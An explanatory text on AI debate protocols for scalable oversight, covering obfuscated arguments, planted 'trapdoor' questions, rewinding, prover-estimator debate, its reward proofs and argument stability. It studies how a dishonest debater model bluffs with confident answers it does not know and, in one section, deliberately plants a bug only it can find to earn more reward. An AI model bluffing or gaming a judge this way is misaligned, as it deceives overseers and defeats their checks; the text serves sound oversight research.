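Writing out every step protects a debate from obfuscation, but it takes too much work when people need far more steps than the AI system does. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a 2024 attempt to recover the efficiency of recursive debate. Alice would write a short argument that relies on her own shortcuts, and Bob would be able to show the judge if she claimed to know answers she didn't.

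### A second oracle for the AI system's shortcuts

The model has two oracles, each of which can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". One represents human judgement, as in doubly-efficient debate. The other represents whatever a trained AI system can answer immediately, such as whether a function in a program does what its documentation promises. The AI oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others. Both debaters can consult the AI oracle, but the judge can consult only the human one.

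If the AI oracle's answers had no connection to anything people understand, no debate could use them. The model therefore assumes that a longer series of steps, each of which a person could check, would lead to the same answer. The number of steps depends on the length of the question.

Suppose Alice claims that a program is correct. Her argument has 1,000 steps, one for each function, and she can assess each function at a glance. To verify one of those assessments, a person would need 1,000 small steps. Writing out the whole argument for people would take 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, steps. A recursive debate would need far fewer:

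1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob disputes one of them, say her assessment of function 212.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps for function 212.
4. Bob disputes one of those.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice writes only 2,000 steps. The saving grows with each level of shortcuts. With three levels of 1,000 steps each, she would write 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

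This works as long as the AI oracle supplies all of Alice's answers. Bob consults the same oracle, finds the answer she changed and disputes it. He does the same at the next level, where both debaters can predict what a person would say.

Now suppose the program has crashed, so both debaters know it has a fault, but the AI oracle answers "I don't know" about every function. Alice writes "correct" next to all 1,000 anyway. If only one function is faulty, 999 of her answers are true. Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. To be sure of finding it, the debaters would have to expand every step, which brings the total back to a million.

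Bob knows that Alice is bluffing because he gets "I don't know" from the oracle too. But he can't prove it to the judge, who can't consult that oracle. The judge can't use human judgement to check, because people can't answer questions about whole functions, whether or not Alice is bluffing. The judge can't take Bob's word for it either, since a dishonest Bob could make the same accusation against a sound argument.

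### A question to which Bob already knows the answer

The proposed repair gives Bob a way to test Alice. He makes up a question like the ones in her argument, but constructs it so that he knows the answer even though the AI oracle does not. The proposal calls this a trapdoor question, and the information that lets Bob answer it is a witness. The new rules are as follows:

1. Alice writes out her argument, as before.
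2. Bob either disputes one of her steps or makes a planted question.
3. If he makes a planted question, he puts it to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may move the debate to the planted question. If the copy says "I don't know", he must dispute a step in Alice's original argument.
5. The debate continues down to a step that a person can check.

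The factoring example shows why this might work. Alice claims that a large number N is prime and denies that any interval contains a divisor. Bob knows from a fast test that N is composite, but he can't find a factor. He can, however, multiply two large primes of his own choosing. For a 2,048-bit product, he needs primes of about 1,024 bits each. Roughly one in 355 odd numbers of that size is prime, so he should find each one in a few hundred runs of the fast test.

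Bob then asks the fresh copy whether his new number has a divisor in an interval he has chosen to contain his smaller prime. If the copy answers "no", as Alice did for N, Bob moves the debate to the new number. Alice has to divide the interval and defend "no" for each part, and this time Bob always knows for which part that answer is false.

With small numbers, Bob might choose 53 and 71, whose product is 3,763. The copy is then the claim that 3,763 has no divisor between 32 and 61. Alice splits this range into 32–46 and 47–61, and Bob disputes the second half. A few splits later, she has to claim that 53 does not divide 3,763, and the judge divides and gets exactly 71. With 1,024-bit primes, this takes about a thousand splits. Bob picks the correct half every time because he knows the factors, whereas in the debate about N itself he would have been guessing.

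Bob has still not found a factor of N, but he has shown that Alice gives definite answers to questions of this kind even when she doesn't know the answers. That leaves no reason to trust what she says about N. If she loses debates for this in training, bluffing no longer helps her win.

Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule also used a copy of a debater, but it could catch only contradictions. A planted question can expose a consistent bluff because Bob knows the answer independently.

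The copy must really be fresh. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) define a proof system in which the verifier can restore an AI model to an earlier saved state, so that its next answer cannot depend on anything that happened after that state. They warn that the guarantee fails if the model can access outside storage that the verifier does not also restore. For example, if Alice could write to a shared file, she might leave a note warning her copies that a test was coming.

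Guan and colleagues instead use rewinding to check a computation without assuming that any AI system is honest. In one experiment, their verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, whereas evaluating the largest computation directly took 67 million. Their method checks a random sample of answers and requires that changing a small fraction of the answers cannot change the result, so it does not cover Alice's argument about the program, where one false answer out of 1,000 is enough to change the result.

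### When Bob can make such questions

The repair requires that Bob can make questions that he can answer and the AI oracle cannot, and that Alice cannot tell these from the questions in real debates. If the numbers in real debates had two factors of equal length and Bob's had one short factor and one long one, a copy of Alice might notice the difference. It could then say "I don't know" to Bob's numbers while Alice kept bluffing about the real ones.

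A counterexample shows that the first requirement can fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, and it is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Let h be a hash function that takes two strings of n bits, x and w, and returns one string of n bits. Consider this problem, which resembles the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve:

Given x, find w such that h(x, w) = 0 (a string of n zeros).

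Anyone can check a proposed w by computing the hash once. To plant a question, Bob needs an x together with a w that works. If n is 256, each attempt to find any such pair succeeds with probability 1 in 2^256, so he would need about 10^77 attempts. Bob therefore can't make a test of this kind without solving a problem as hard as the one he wants to set for Alice.

A small change to the problem makes planting easy:

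Given x and y, find w such that h(x, w) = y.

Bob chooses x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w) and gives Alice only x and y. This takes him one computation, while Alice would again need an astronomical number of attempts to find w. Every pair planted this way has a solution, whereas about 37% of random pairs have none if h behaves like a random function. But nobody with realistic computing power can tell a planted pair from a random one without seeing w.

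*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the second problem works because Bob can choose the output y. In the first problem, the output had to be zero, so he could not start from a solution and work backwards.

The same freedom lets people plant solutions in other hard problems. One is finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other. Bob can take a random network, pick a group and add the missing links between its members. Another is making each variable true or false so that a long list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", all hold. Bob can choose the values first and then place the "nots" so that every condition holds.

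These planted questions rely on assumptions about what is hard to compute, and Guan and colleagues say AI is increasingly bringing such assumptions under scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long problems like the one with "or" and "not" must take in the worst case. The results, if correct, also give a faster algorithm for a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Bob would be worse off if someone found a fast way to recognise planted questions that did not also solve the real ones. A fast way to solve Alice's subproblems would not hurt him, because he could use it to find the flaw directly.

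### Shortest and longest paths

One could try to guarantee that planting is always possible by restricting the questions that come up in debates. In many problems, a simple program checks whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Each such problem has a reverse, whose acceptable solutions are exactly those the original program would reject. The restriction would require that the reverse of every question also comes up, and that neither version is more than polynomially more common than the other.

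Bob can then always make a test. He picks a question and a candidate solution in any way he likes and runs the checking program. If the program accepts the candidate, he asks the original question, and if it rejects the candidate, he asks the reverse. Either way, he has a solution to the question he asks. His questions may differ somewhat in frequency from the real ones, but he can correct this by discarding some at random.

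But a problem can be easy while its reverse is very hard. For example, a computer can quickly determine, even on a huge map, whether there is a route between two towns that uses at most 50 roads and never passes through the same place twice. The reverse problem is to determine whether there is a route that uses more than 50 roads, again with no repeated places. This is the longest-path problem, which is NP-hard.

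Bob plants an easy question if he draws a route with 40 roads and a hard one if he draws a route with 63. An honest Alice who can answer every shortest-path question would also have to handle longest-path questions in her debates. The restriction makes planting easy for Bob, but it requires assuming that the debaters can solve problems that may be far too hard for them.

### What if Alice says "I don't know"?

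One reader of the proposal asked why the copy of Alice could not reply "I don't know" to Bob's question. Under the rules above, that reply does not hurt Alice, because Bob must then go back to guessing which of her original steps to dispute. The reader added that if Alice knew the secret factors of N, a copy would notice that it did not know the factors of Bob's number, and might behave differently as a result.

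Making Alice lose whenever her copy admits ignorance would be unfair to honest debaters. Suppose she has correctly argued that a program works and can assess every function in it. Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her copy for the factors. The copy would truthfully say that it does not know, and Alice would lose even though the question had nothing to do with the program. Bob could defeat any true claim this way, so the debate would not be complete.

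The researchers replied that the rules would need to link the difficulty of Bob's questions to that of Alice's steps in some way. If she kept saying "I don't know" to questions no harder than her own steps, that would be evidence that she did not know the answers to her own steps either. If she could answer 90% of questions of a certain kind, she would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing ten randomly chosen ones in a row. This calculation does not apply if Bob can choose ten unusually hard questions.

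Such a link is plausible in the factoring example, because numbers made in the same way should be about equally hard to factor. It is much less clear which functions in a program would count as equally difficult, since two functions of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. The researchers said they did not know how to make the protocol work, because they could not define the required similarity in a precise and useful way.

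Planted questions are also hard to write when the debate is about translating Klingon. To test whether Alice knows what a word means, Bob would need a passage whose meaning he knows and can prove to a judge who reads only English. If he could prove that, the debaters could probably have settled the original question the same way.

Planting also requires questions to have some structure that Bob can use, such as multiplying being easy and factoring hard. Li and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that debate theory cannot progress further while it treats human judgement as a black box. If the judge's answer to one question gives no information about the answer to any other, Bob cannot construct a relevant test.

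The researchers hoped that a sharp gap like the one in factoring, where a debater has either the factor or almost nothing, occurs only in problems that also have structure a debate can exploit. They asked for a natural problem that divides into hard subproblems for which nobody can plant questions, since it would show where the approach fails. They also suggested that the questions in an AI system's training data might be a natural standard of similarity. In their next protocol, prover-estimator debate, Bob states how likely he thinks each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of having to prove that she is bluffing, and she has to show where his estimates are wrong.

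## Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate moves the job of finding a mistake from Bob to Alice. Alice, the prover, divides claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the coder probably can't either. As the estimator, the reviewer only has to give low probabilities to the claims that the code works. A coder who knows the code is sound can respond with good tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the reviewer may doubt each test individually and still have to accept that together the tests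 make the code likely to work.

### Rounds and rewards

The debate moves down an argument tree with d levels. At each level, Alice divides the current claim into q subclaims, and an agreed rule determines from their truth values whether the claim is true. Under the simplest rule, the claim is true only if all its subclaims are true.

The designers also choose the number ρ, which limits how sensitive an honest argument may be to errors. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most some amount, the probability that his estimates imply for the claim may be off by at most ρ times that amount. The rewards use the ratio r = 1/ρ. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, a debate goes as follows:

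1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability, p_d, that it is true, and a random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. Alice receives r^(d+1) if the draw agrees with her answer, and otherwise nothing.
2. At level k, starting with k = d, Alice says whether Bob's probability p_k for the current claim is too low (s_k = 1), too high (s_k = −1) or about right (s_k = 0). She then divides the claim into q subclaims.
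3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He may make one estimate conditional on another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. The agreed rule then gives M = 1 if the claim comes out true and M = 0 if it does not. Alice receives r^k × s_k × (M − p_k).
5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes p_(k−1). Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the debate reaches the bottom of the tree.
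6. Alice says whether p_0 is too low, too high or about right. The judge then decides whether the last claim is true (J = 1) or false (J = 0), and Alice receives s_0 × (J − p_0).

Bob loses whatever Alice receives, and gains whatever she loses.

The rewards at levels d to 1 test whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. Averaged over the random draws, M equals the probability of the claim implied by his estimates for the subclaims. Suppose he first gave the claim a probability of 50%, and his new estimates imply 80%. Alice gains 0.3 × r^k on average if she said 50% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high.

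Only the last reward involves the judge. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so with ρ = 4 and ten levels, the last reward can be about four million times as large as the first.

### Why bluffing stops paying

Suppose a program with four functions has crashed. Both debaters know that exactly one function is faulty, but not which one. Alice still claims that all four functions are correct, and therefore that the program is correct.

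Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each has a 75% chance of being true. Alice gets nothing at the start, because the random draw never matches her claim. She also gets nothing for inconsistency, because Bob's estimates for the functions also imply that the program is faulty.

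She now has to pick a function. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 1/4 when the function is correct, which happens three times out of four, and loses 3/4 when it is faulty. Her average gain is 3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0. It is also zero if she says that 75% is too high. With q subclaims, one of them false, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and her average gain is still zero.

This also works for the logical tree with 1,024 leaves, one of them false. Bob gives each of the two subclaims at the first split a 50% chance of being true, each subclaim at the next split 75%, then 87.5%, and so on down to 1,023/1,024 at the leaves. In a recursive debate where Bob has to guess, Alice wins 1,023 times out of 1,024. Here she still picks a true leaf nearly every time, but she gains only 1/1,024 when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false, so her average gain is zero.

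In these examples, Bob knows that the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere. In real arguments, some places are more likely to contain it than others. A long function without tests, for instance, is more likely to contain the bug than a short one with tests. Bob has to take into account every such clue that Alice could use. The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt from Dwork and colleagues.

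A weather forecast illustrates the idea. A forecaster who says "30%" on many days does not know which of them will be rainy. But a gambler cannot make money by betting against the forecasts if it rains on 30% of those days and the gambler cannot find a group of days on which the forecasts are systematically too high or too low. The forecasts are then as good as the truth for anyone who knows no more than the gambler.

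In the debate, Alice is the gambler. The proof uses a family of tests that someone could compute by running Alice's strategy a few times. Each test takes a claim, its subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a list of truth values, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if replacing the correct truth values with ones drawn from his probabilities changes every test's average result by less than a small number δ.

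Alice's rewards are results of such tests, which limits what she can earn at each level. Replacing the values drawn from Bob's probabilities with the correct ones changes her average reward by less than δ. With the correct values, M is the truth about the current claim, so her only remaining reward comes from betting that Bob's estimate of that claim was too high or too low. He gave that estimate one level higher, where it was also indistinguishable from the truth, so the bet earns her at most δ on average. She can therefore earn at most 2δ per level on average.

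The soundness theorem adds up these amounts. For any strategy Alice chooses, there is an estimator who keeps her average reward to at most

r^(d+1) × (the share of questions she answers correctly) + η

where η can be as small as the designers like, if Bob is allowed enough computation. The proof does not assume that Alice's argument is stable or that anyone can answer her subclaims.

### How much computation Bob needs

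Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure Bob's work by the size of a circuit in which any gate may consult Alice's strategy. It is at most

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question in bits. The factor d²/η² appears because Bob has to keep δ to roughly η/2d for the total over d levels to stay below η. The exponential factor appears because q subclaims can be true or false in 2^q combinations, and Bob's circuit represents the probability of each one.

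Dividing each claim into ten subclaims instead of five multiplies the bound by 65,536. With 100 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^90. The bound therefore shows how Bob's work grows as the tree gets deeper, for a small, fixed q, but it isn't a realistic estimate of how much work he has to do.

Even then, the saving depends on ρ. The theorem is useful only if η is well below r^(d+1), the reward at stake for a correct answer. Each extra level divides that reward by ρ, which multiplies 1/η² by ρ², and multiplies the number of leaves by q. So in a deep tree, this bound improves on examining every leaf only if q is larger than ρ².

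The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a way to build one:

- Start with arbitrary estimates, for example that every combination of truth values is equally likely.
- Look for a test in the family whose average result differs by at least δ between the estimates and the truth.
- Shift the estimates slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
- Repeat until no such test is left.

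This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess in small steps. The limit on the number of corrections it needs depends on the number of combinations and on δ, not on how hard the original questions are. The finished estimator is a list of these corrections, each of which uses Alice's strategy, so its circuit is not much larger than hers.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because checking whether a test finds a difference requires the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that getting those answers would take exponential computing power. The theorem proves that a small circuit with the right behaviour exists, but gives no practical way to find it. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau asked whether this guarantee might be too weak to matter in practice. Developers have to hope that ordinary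 training will produce such an estimator. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried the protocol on small language models, and training did not produce one.

### How an honest prover wins

The rewards grow so that Alice can penalize Bob for giving everything a low probability when she is right. Otherwise, doing so would be an easy way for him to win.

Now suppose that the program with four functions is correct and that Alice can show that each function works. The claim is true only if all four subclaims are true, so ρ = 4 and r = 1/4. The tree has one level of division, so d = 1 and the first reward is r² = 1/16. An honest Bob gives the claim a probability of 100%, and Alice receives 1/16.

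A dishonest Bob says 50% instead. Alice then gets the first reward only half the time, so her average falls to 1/32 and Bob gains 1/32. But he now has to give probabilities for the four functions, and he has two obvious ways to continue.

He can immediately correct himself and give every function 100%. His estimates then imply that the program is certainly correct, although he has just said 50%. Alice said 50% was too low, so she receives 1/4 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/8.

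Alternatively, he can stay consistent by spreading the error over the subclaims. He says there is a 50% chance that one of the four functions is faulty and that it could equally be any of them, so each has a 12.5% chance of being faulty. Alice's average reward for inconsistency is then zero. She picks any function and says that his 87.5% probability that it is correct is too low. The judge finds that the function is correct, and she receives 1 − 0.875 = 1/8.

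| Bob's estimates | First reward | Consistency | Judge's ruling | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everything | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 50%, then 100% for each function | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 | 5/32 |
| 50%, then 87.5% for each function | 1/32 | 0 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

Either way, Bob gains 1/32 at the start and loses 1/8 later. If the rewards did not grow (r = 1), he would gain 1/2 at the start by saying 50% and lose only 1/8 at the end by spreading the error, so lying would increase his total reward.

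The general proof follows Bob's error down the tree. Let e_k be the difference between p_k and the truth about the current claim, which is 1 or 0. Alice knows the truth, so she always names the right direction, and she always picks the subclaim on which Bob's error is largest. Her average rewards are then:

- at the start, r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d)
- at each level k from d to 1, at least r^k × (e_k − ρe_(k−1))
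- at the bottom, e_0

The second line is where stability matters. No subclaim estimate is off by more than e_(k−1), so the probability that Bob's estimates imply for the claim is off by at most ρe_(k−1). The rest of his original error, e_k, must show up as an inconsistency. Because r = 1/ρ, the second line equals r^k e_k − r^(k−1) e_(k−1), and most of the terms cancel when we add up the levels:

(r^d e_d − r^(d−1) e_(d−1)) + … + (r e_1 − e_0) = r^d e_d − e_0

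The term −e_0 is a possible loss for Alice, equal to the error that Bob has managed to carry all the way to the bottom. The judge's ruling then pays her e_0, which cancels it. Adding the first reward gives her at least

r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d) + r^d e_d = r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e_d

Since r is at most 1, the last term is never negative. Alice therefore gets at least r^(d+1) whatever Bob does, and the bigger his initial lie, the more she is guaranteed. In the example, the formula gives 1/16 + (1/4 − 1/16) × 0.5 = 5/32, as in the table.

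This guarantee holds however much computing power Bob has, but Alice must be able to divide the claim in a sufficiently stable way and answer every subclaim that comes up. Irving stressed the second requirement in the discussion of the protocol, noting that the algebra behind IP = PSPACE can always turn a problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but that this doesn't help if Alice does not know the answers to the new subclaims.

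If Alice's argument is less stable than the designers assumed, Bob can gain by lying. Suppose the correct program has 100 functions instead of four, but the rewards still use r = 1/4. Bob says 50% and gives each function a 0.5% chance of being faulty. He still gains 1/32, or about 0.031, at the start, and loses only 0.005 from the judge's ruling. The designers could set ρ to 100, but Alice's guaranteed reward would then fall from 1/16 to 1/10,000, even with a single level of division.

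An unstable argument for a true claim can therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an unstable argument for a false claim. Alice needs only one stable way to divide the problem, and training should teach her to use it if she can find it. The theorems do not establish how often stable arguments exist.

### The error in the 2025 preprint

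The first version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had a mistake in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors. The mistake was in the definition of stability, which limited errors in Bob's conditional probabilities when it should have limited errors in each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability.

To see the difference, suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 pieces of evidence hold up, and all 99 do. Bob gives each piece a probability in order, and each probability may depend on how the earlier pieces turned out. The preprint considered the case where all of these conditional probabilities are nearly right. If each is off by at most 10 percentage points, at most about ten pieces of evidence fail in a typical draw from Bob's probabilities. The chance that 50 fail is less than one in a billion, so the claim looks extremely stable.

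But Bob can treat the failures as correlated rather than nearly independent. He can say that there is a 19.8% chance that 50 of the 99 pieces of evidence fail together, with every set of 50 equally likely. Each piece then has an overall failure probability of 0.198 × 50/99, or 10%, so Alice cannot find one whose overall probability is off by more than 10 points, yet his probability for the claim itself is off by 19.8 points. Some of his conditional probabilities are badly wrong, because once a few pieces have failed he expects many more to fail. The preprint's definition did not protect against such an estimator.

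The preprint's theorem required the error in a claim to be at most half as large as the largest error in its subclaims. In this example, the claim's error is nearly twice as large as the largest subclaim error. The corrected definition covers every way the errors might depend on one another, and gives ρ = 99/50, or 1.98. Under this definition, ρ is never less than 1 for a claim that depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always suppose that the relevant subclaims fail together. The repaired proof therefore lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level and relies on the rewards growing just as fast.

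### Why Alice has to commit first

Together, the two theorems show that Alice has a reason to be honest. If she answers every question correctly and has stable arguments, she earns at least r^(d+1) per question. If she answers only a fraction of them correctly, a good estimator limits her to that fraction of r^(d+1) plus η per question. If η is 1% of r^(d+1), a strategy that is wrong on more than 1% of questions earns less than honesty.

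This reasoning assumes that Bob responds to the strategy Alice has adopted. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Alice has to be the leader because the proof builds Bob's estimates from tests that use her strategy, and those estimates may fail against a different one.

Suppose that across many faulty programs with four functions each, the longest function contains the bug half the time. If Alice picks functions at random, she cannot gain on average when Bob gives each one a 75% chance of being correct. If she then learns to pick the longest function and say that 75% is too high, she gains 0.25 on average, because only half of the longest functions are correct. Bob then has to lower his estimate for the longest function to 50%. An honest Alice does not have to adapt to Bob's strategy, because her guarantee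 holds against every Bob.

Training would therefore have to keep Bob close to his best reply while Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training methods that converge to this kind of equilibrium. They also note that developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. If she cannot find stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer, her reward should stay below a known threshold, and developers will see the failure.

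The soundness guarantee is about averages, so it is little help in judging who is right in a particular debate. Suppose Alice answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the questions look alike to both debaters. Bob cannot tell which ten she got wrong, so his best estimate is that each answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Alice receives 0.9 × r^(d+1) on average for every question, including the ten she got wrong. Her reward would increase if she answered more questions correctly, which is what training needs, but you cannot tell from her reward on one question whether that answer is correct.

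In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including four of the July paper's six authors, published a protocol that removes both limitations. Alice divides the claim and states whether each subclaim is true. If the claim is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Bob shows this and she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

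For the program with four functions, Bob picks each with probability 1/4, so 11 debates would catch a lie about 96% of the time. This holds for each individual question, and following the protocol honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect that to make training much more stable. However, they have to repeat the debate. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so Bob finds the false leaf once in 1,024 debates on average, and catching Alice with 95% probability would take about 3,100 debates.

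Prover-estimator debate does not avoid this difficulty. With the same values, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/2,048 per debate, while the judge's final ruling can change her reward by nearly a full point. Under the protocol, Alice gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, but her reward for honesty is also tiny if honest arguments have the same fragile structure.

### The original examples

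Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She did not believe the protocol solved the 2020 examples, and found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading. Irving agreed. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

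Barnes's objection concerns completeness, since the protocol can still reject honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. She noted that the preprint's definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but Alice's guaranteed reward for them can be very small. If each claim depends on 30 subclaims, ρ is 30, and with three levels of division her guaranteed reward is 1/30^4, or 1/810,000.

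The judge would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 30 necessary steps. Bob gives the conclusion a 50% chance of being right and each step a 1/60 chance of being wrong. Alice objects that Bob's 59/60 probability for one of the steps is too low. She gains 1/60 if the judge rules correctly and loses 59/60 if the judge mistakenly rejects the step. If the judge makes this mistake 2% of the time, her average is 0.98 × 1/60 − 0.02 × 59/60, a loss of about 0.003, so she would do better not to object. She gains on average only if the judge is right more than about 98.3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano encountered nearly the same requirement with their lay judges in 2020. The theorems avoid it by treating the judge's answers as correct, so they also don't cover judges with a systematic bias.

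### A flaw that only Alice knows

The soundness theorem depends on Bob having access to whatever Alice knows. In the proof, both debaters can use the same set of functions, and Bob's circuit can consult Alice's strategy at every gate.

Without shared knowledge, Alice can get a much larger reward by lying than by being honest. Suppose she deliberately puts a bug in one of the four functions and claims the program is correct. Bob knows that exactly one function is faulty but can't tell which, so he gives each a 75% probability of being correct. Alice picks the function with the bug and says 75% is too high. The judge agrees, and she receives 0.75, which is 12 times the 1/16 she could get by honestly defending a correct program against an honest Bob. Although she has exposed the flaw in her own argument, she still learns from the reward to make false claims with flaws that only she can find.

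The commenter who raised this case with Irving accepted that there might be good reasons to assume the debaters are the same model or similar ones, but could not find the assumption stated anywhere. Irving conceded that the researchers had failed to spell it out because they had worked with it for so many years, and that the word "heuristic" did not appear in the final text.

Using two copies of one model may not be enough, because while writing her argument Alice can learn things that Bob does not see. Irving therefore also wants Bob to have access to her reasoning or her information. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

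## Stable arguments and how common they are

Even if Bob knows everything Alice knows, prover-estimator debate gives an honest Alice a worthwhile reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

### How ρ measures stability

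Alice divides a claim into q subclaims, and a rule M works out from their truth values whether the claim is true. Let z be the list of correct truth values, and let z′ be a list drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Under the July 2026 definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the division is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every set of probabilities Bob could give:

if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε

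In words, errors in the subclaims can grow by a factor of at most ρ, however Bob supposes they are related to each other.

Suppose the claim is that most of 30 studies favour a drug, and 20 of them do. Bob has to overturn five to remove the majority, since that leaves 15 of 30. He can say there is an 8% chance that five of the 20 favourable studies are wrong together, with any five equally likely. Each study is then wrong with probability 8% × 5/20, or 2%, so an error of 2 points in each subclaim produces an error of 8 points in the claim. He cannot do better, because if each of the 20 studies is wrong at most 2% of the time, the average number of wrong studies is at most 0.4, so five or more can be wrong at most 0.4/5, or 8%, of the time. Therefore ρ = 20/5 = 4.

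Suppose a claim holds only if all q of its subclaims do, and all of them are true. Bob can say that at most one subclaim is wrong and give each a probability ε of being wrong. The claim is then wrong with probability qε, so ρ = q. With 30 subclaims, an error of 2 percentage points in each becomes an error of 60 points in the claim.

The value of ρ depends on the evidence as well as the rule. For the claim about the drug, it falls quickly as the majority grows:

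| Studies in favour, out of 30 | Studies Bob must overturn | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 |

A majority of one is as fragile as a proof with 16 necessary steps. In a 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared stability to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. The measure ρ is stricter because it also covers cases where several studies are wrong together.

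A claim and its denial can differ greatly in stability. If all 100 functions in a program work, ρ is 100 for the claim that the program is correct. If one function is faulty and Alice knows which, ρ is 1 for the claim that the program is incorrect, because only an error about that function could change the verdict. An honest debater who can point to a flaw therefore has the most stable argument possible.

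Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals a quantity that mathematicians already use to study functions with yes-or-no inputs, called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of inputs that changes the output if all of them are flipped at once. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible value of

Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each input i, the weights of the blocks containing i sum to at most 1

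Multiplying each weight by ε gives Bob's probability that exactly the subclaims in that block are wrong. The limit on the weights means that no subclaim is wrong with probability above ε, and the sum of the weights, also multiplied by ε, becomes the error in the claim. In the drug example, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 favourable studies, and each study is in 3,876 of them. Each block can therefore have a weight of 1/3,876, which gives a total of 4. In the conjunction, each subclaim is its own block with a weight of 1, so the total is q.

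### What stability is worth in training

Training works only if honest answers receive noticeably more reward than dishonest ones. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this gap in reward is about 1/ρ^d in prover-estimator debate, where d is the number of levels in the argument tree. In a recursive debate where Bob picks subclaims at random, it is about 1/q^d.

A tree with three levels and ten subclaims per claim has 1,000 leaves. If each claim in this tree needs at least seven of its subclaims to be true, and eight are, then overturning two of the eight is enough to make the claim fail, so ρ = 8/2 = 4.

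| Argument | ρ | Gap in prover-estimator debate | Gap with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten needed, eight true | 4 | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| All ten needed, all true | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

False subclaims are easier to find in the stable tree because a false conclusion requires more of them. If Alice defends a false claim by saying that eight subclaims are true, at most six are, so at least two of the eight are false. Someone who picks one of the eight at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, and at least a 1 in 64 chance of doing so at all three levels. In the conjunction, only one of her ten subclaims has to be false, so the chance can be as low as 1 in 10 at each level and 1 in 1,000 overall.

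The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is smaller than this gap by another factor of ρ, which makes it 1/256 for the stable tree and 1/10,000 for the conjunction. A better protocol might remove that factor but could not do much more, because Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that a single check can separate true from false versions of the argument by at most 1/ρ^d, or 1/64 for the stable tree.

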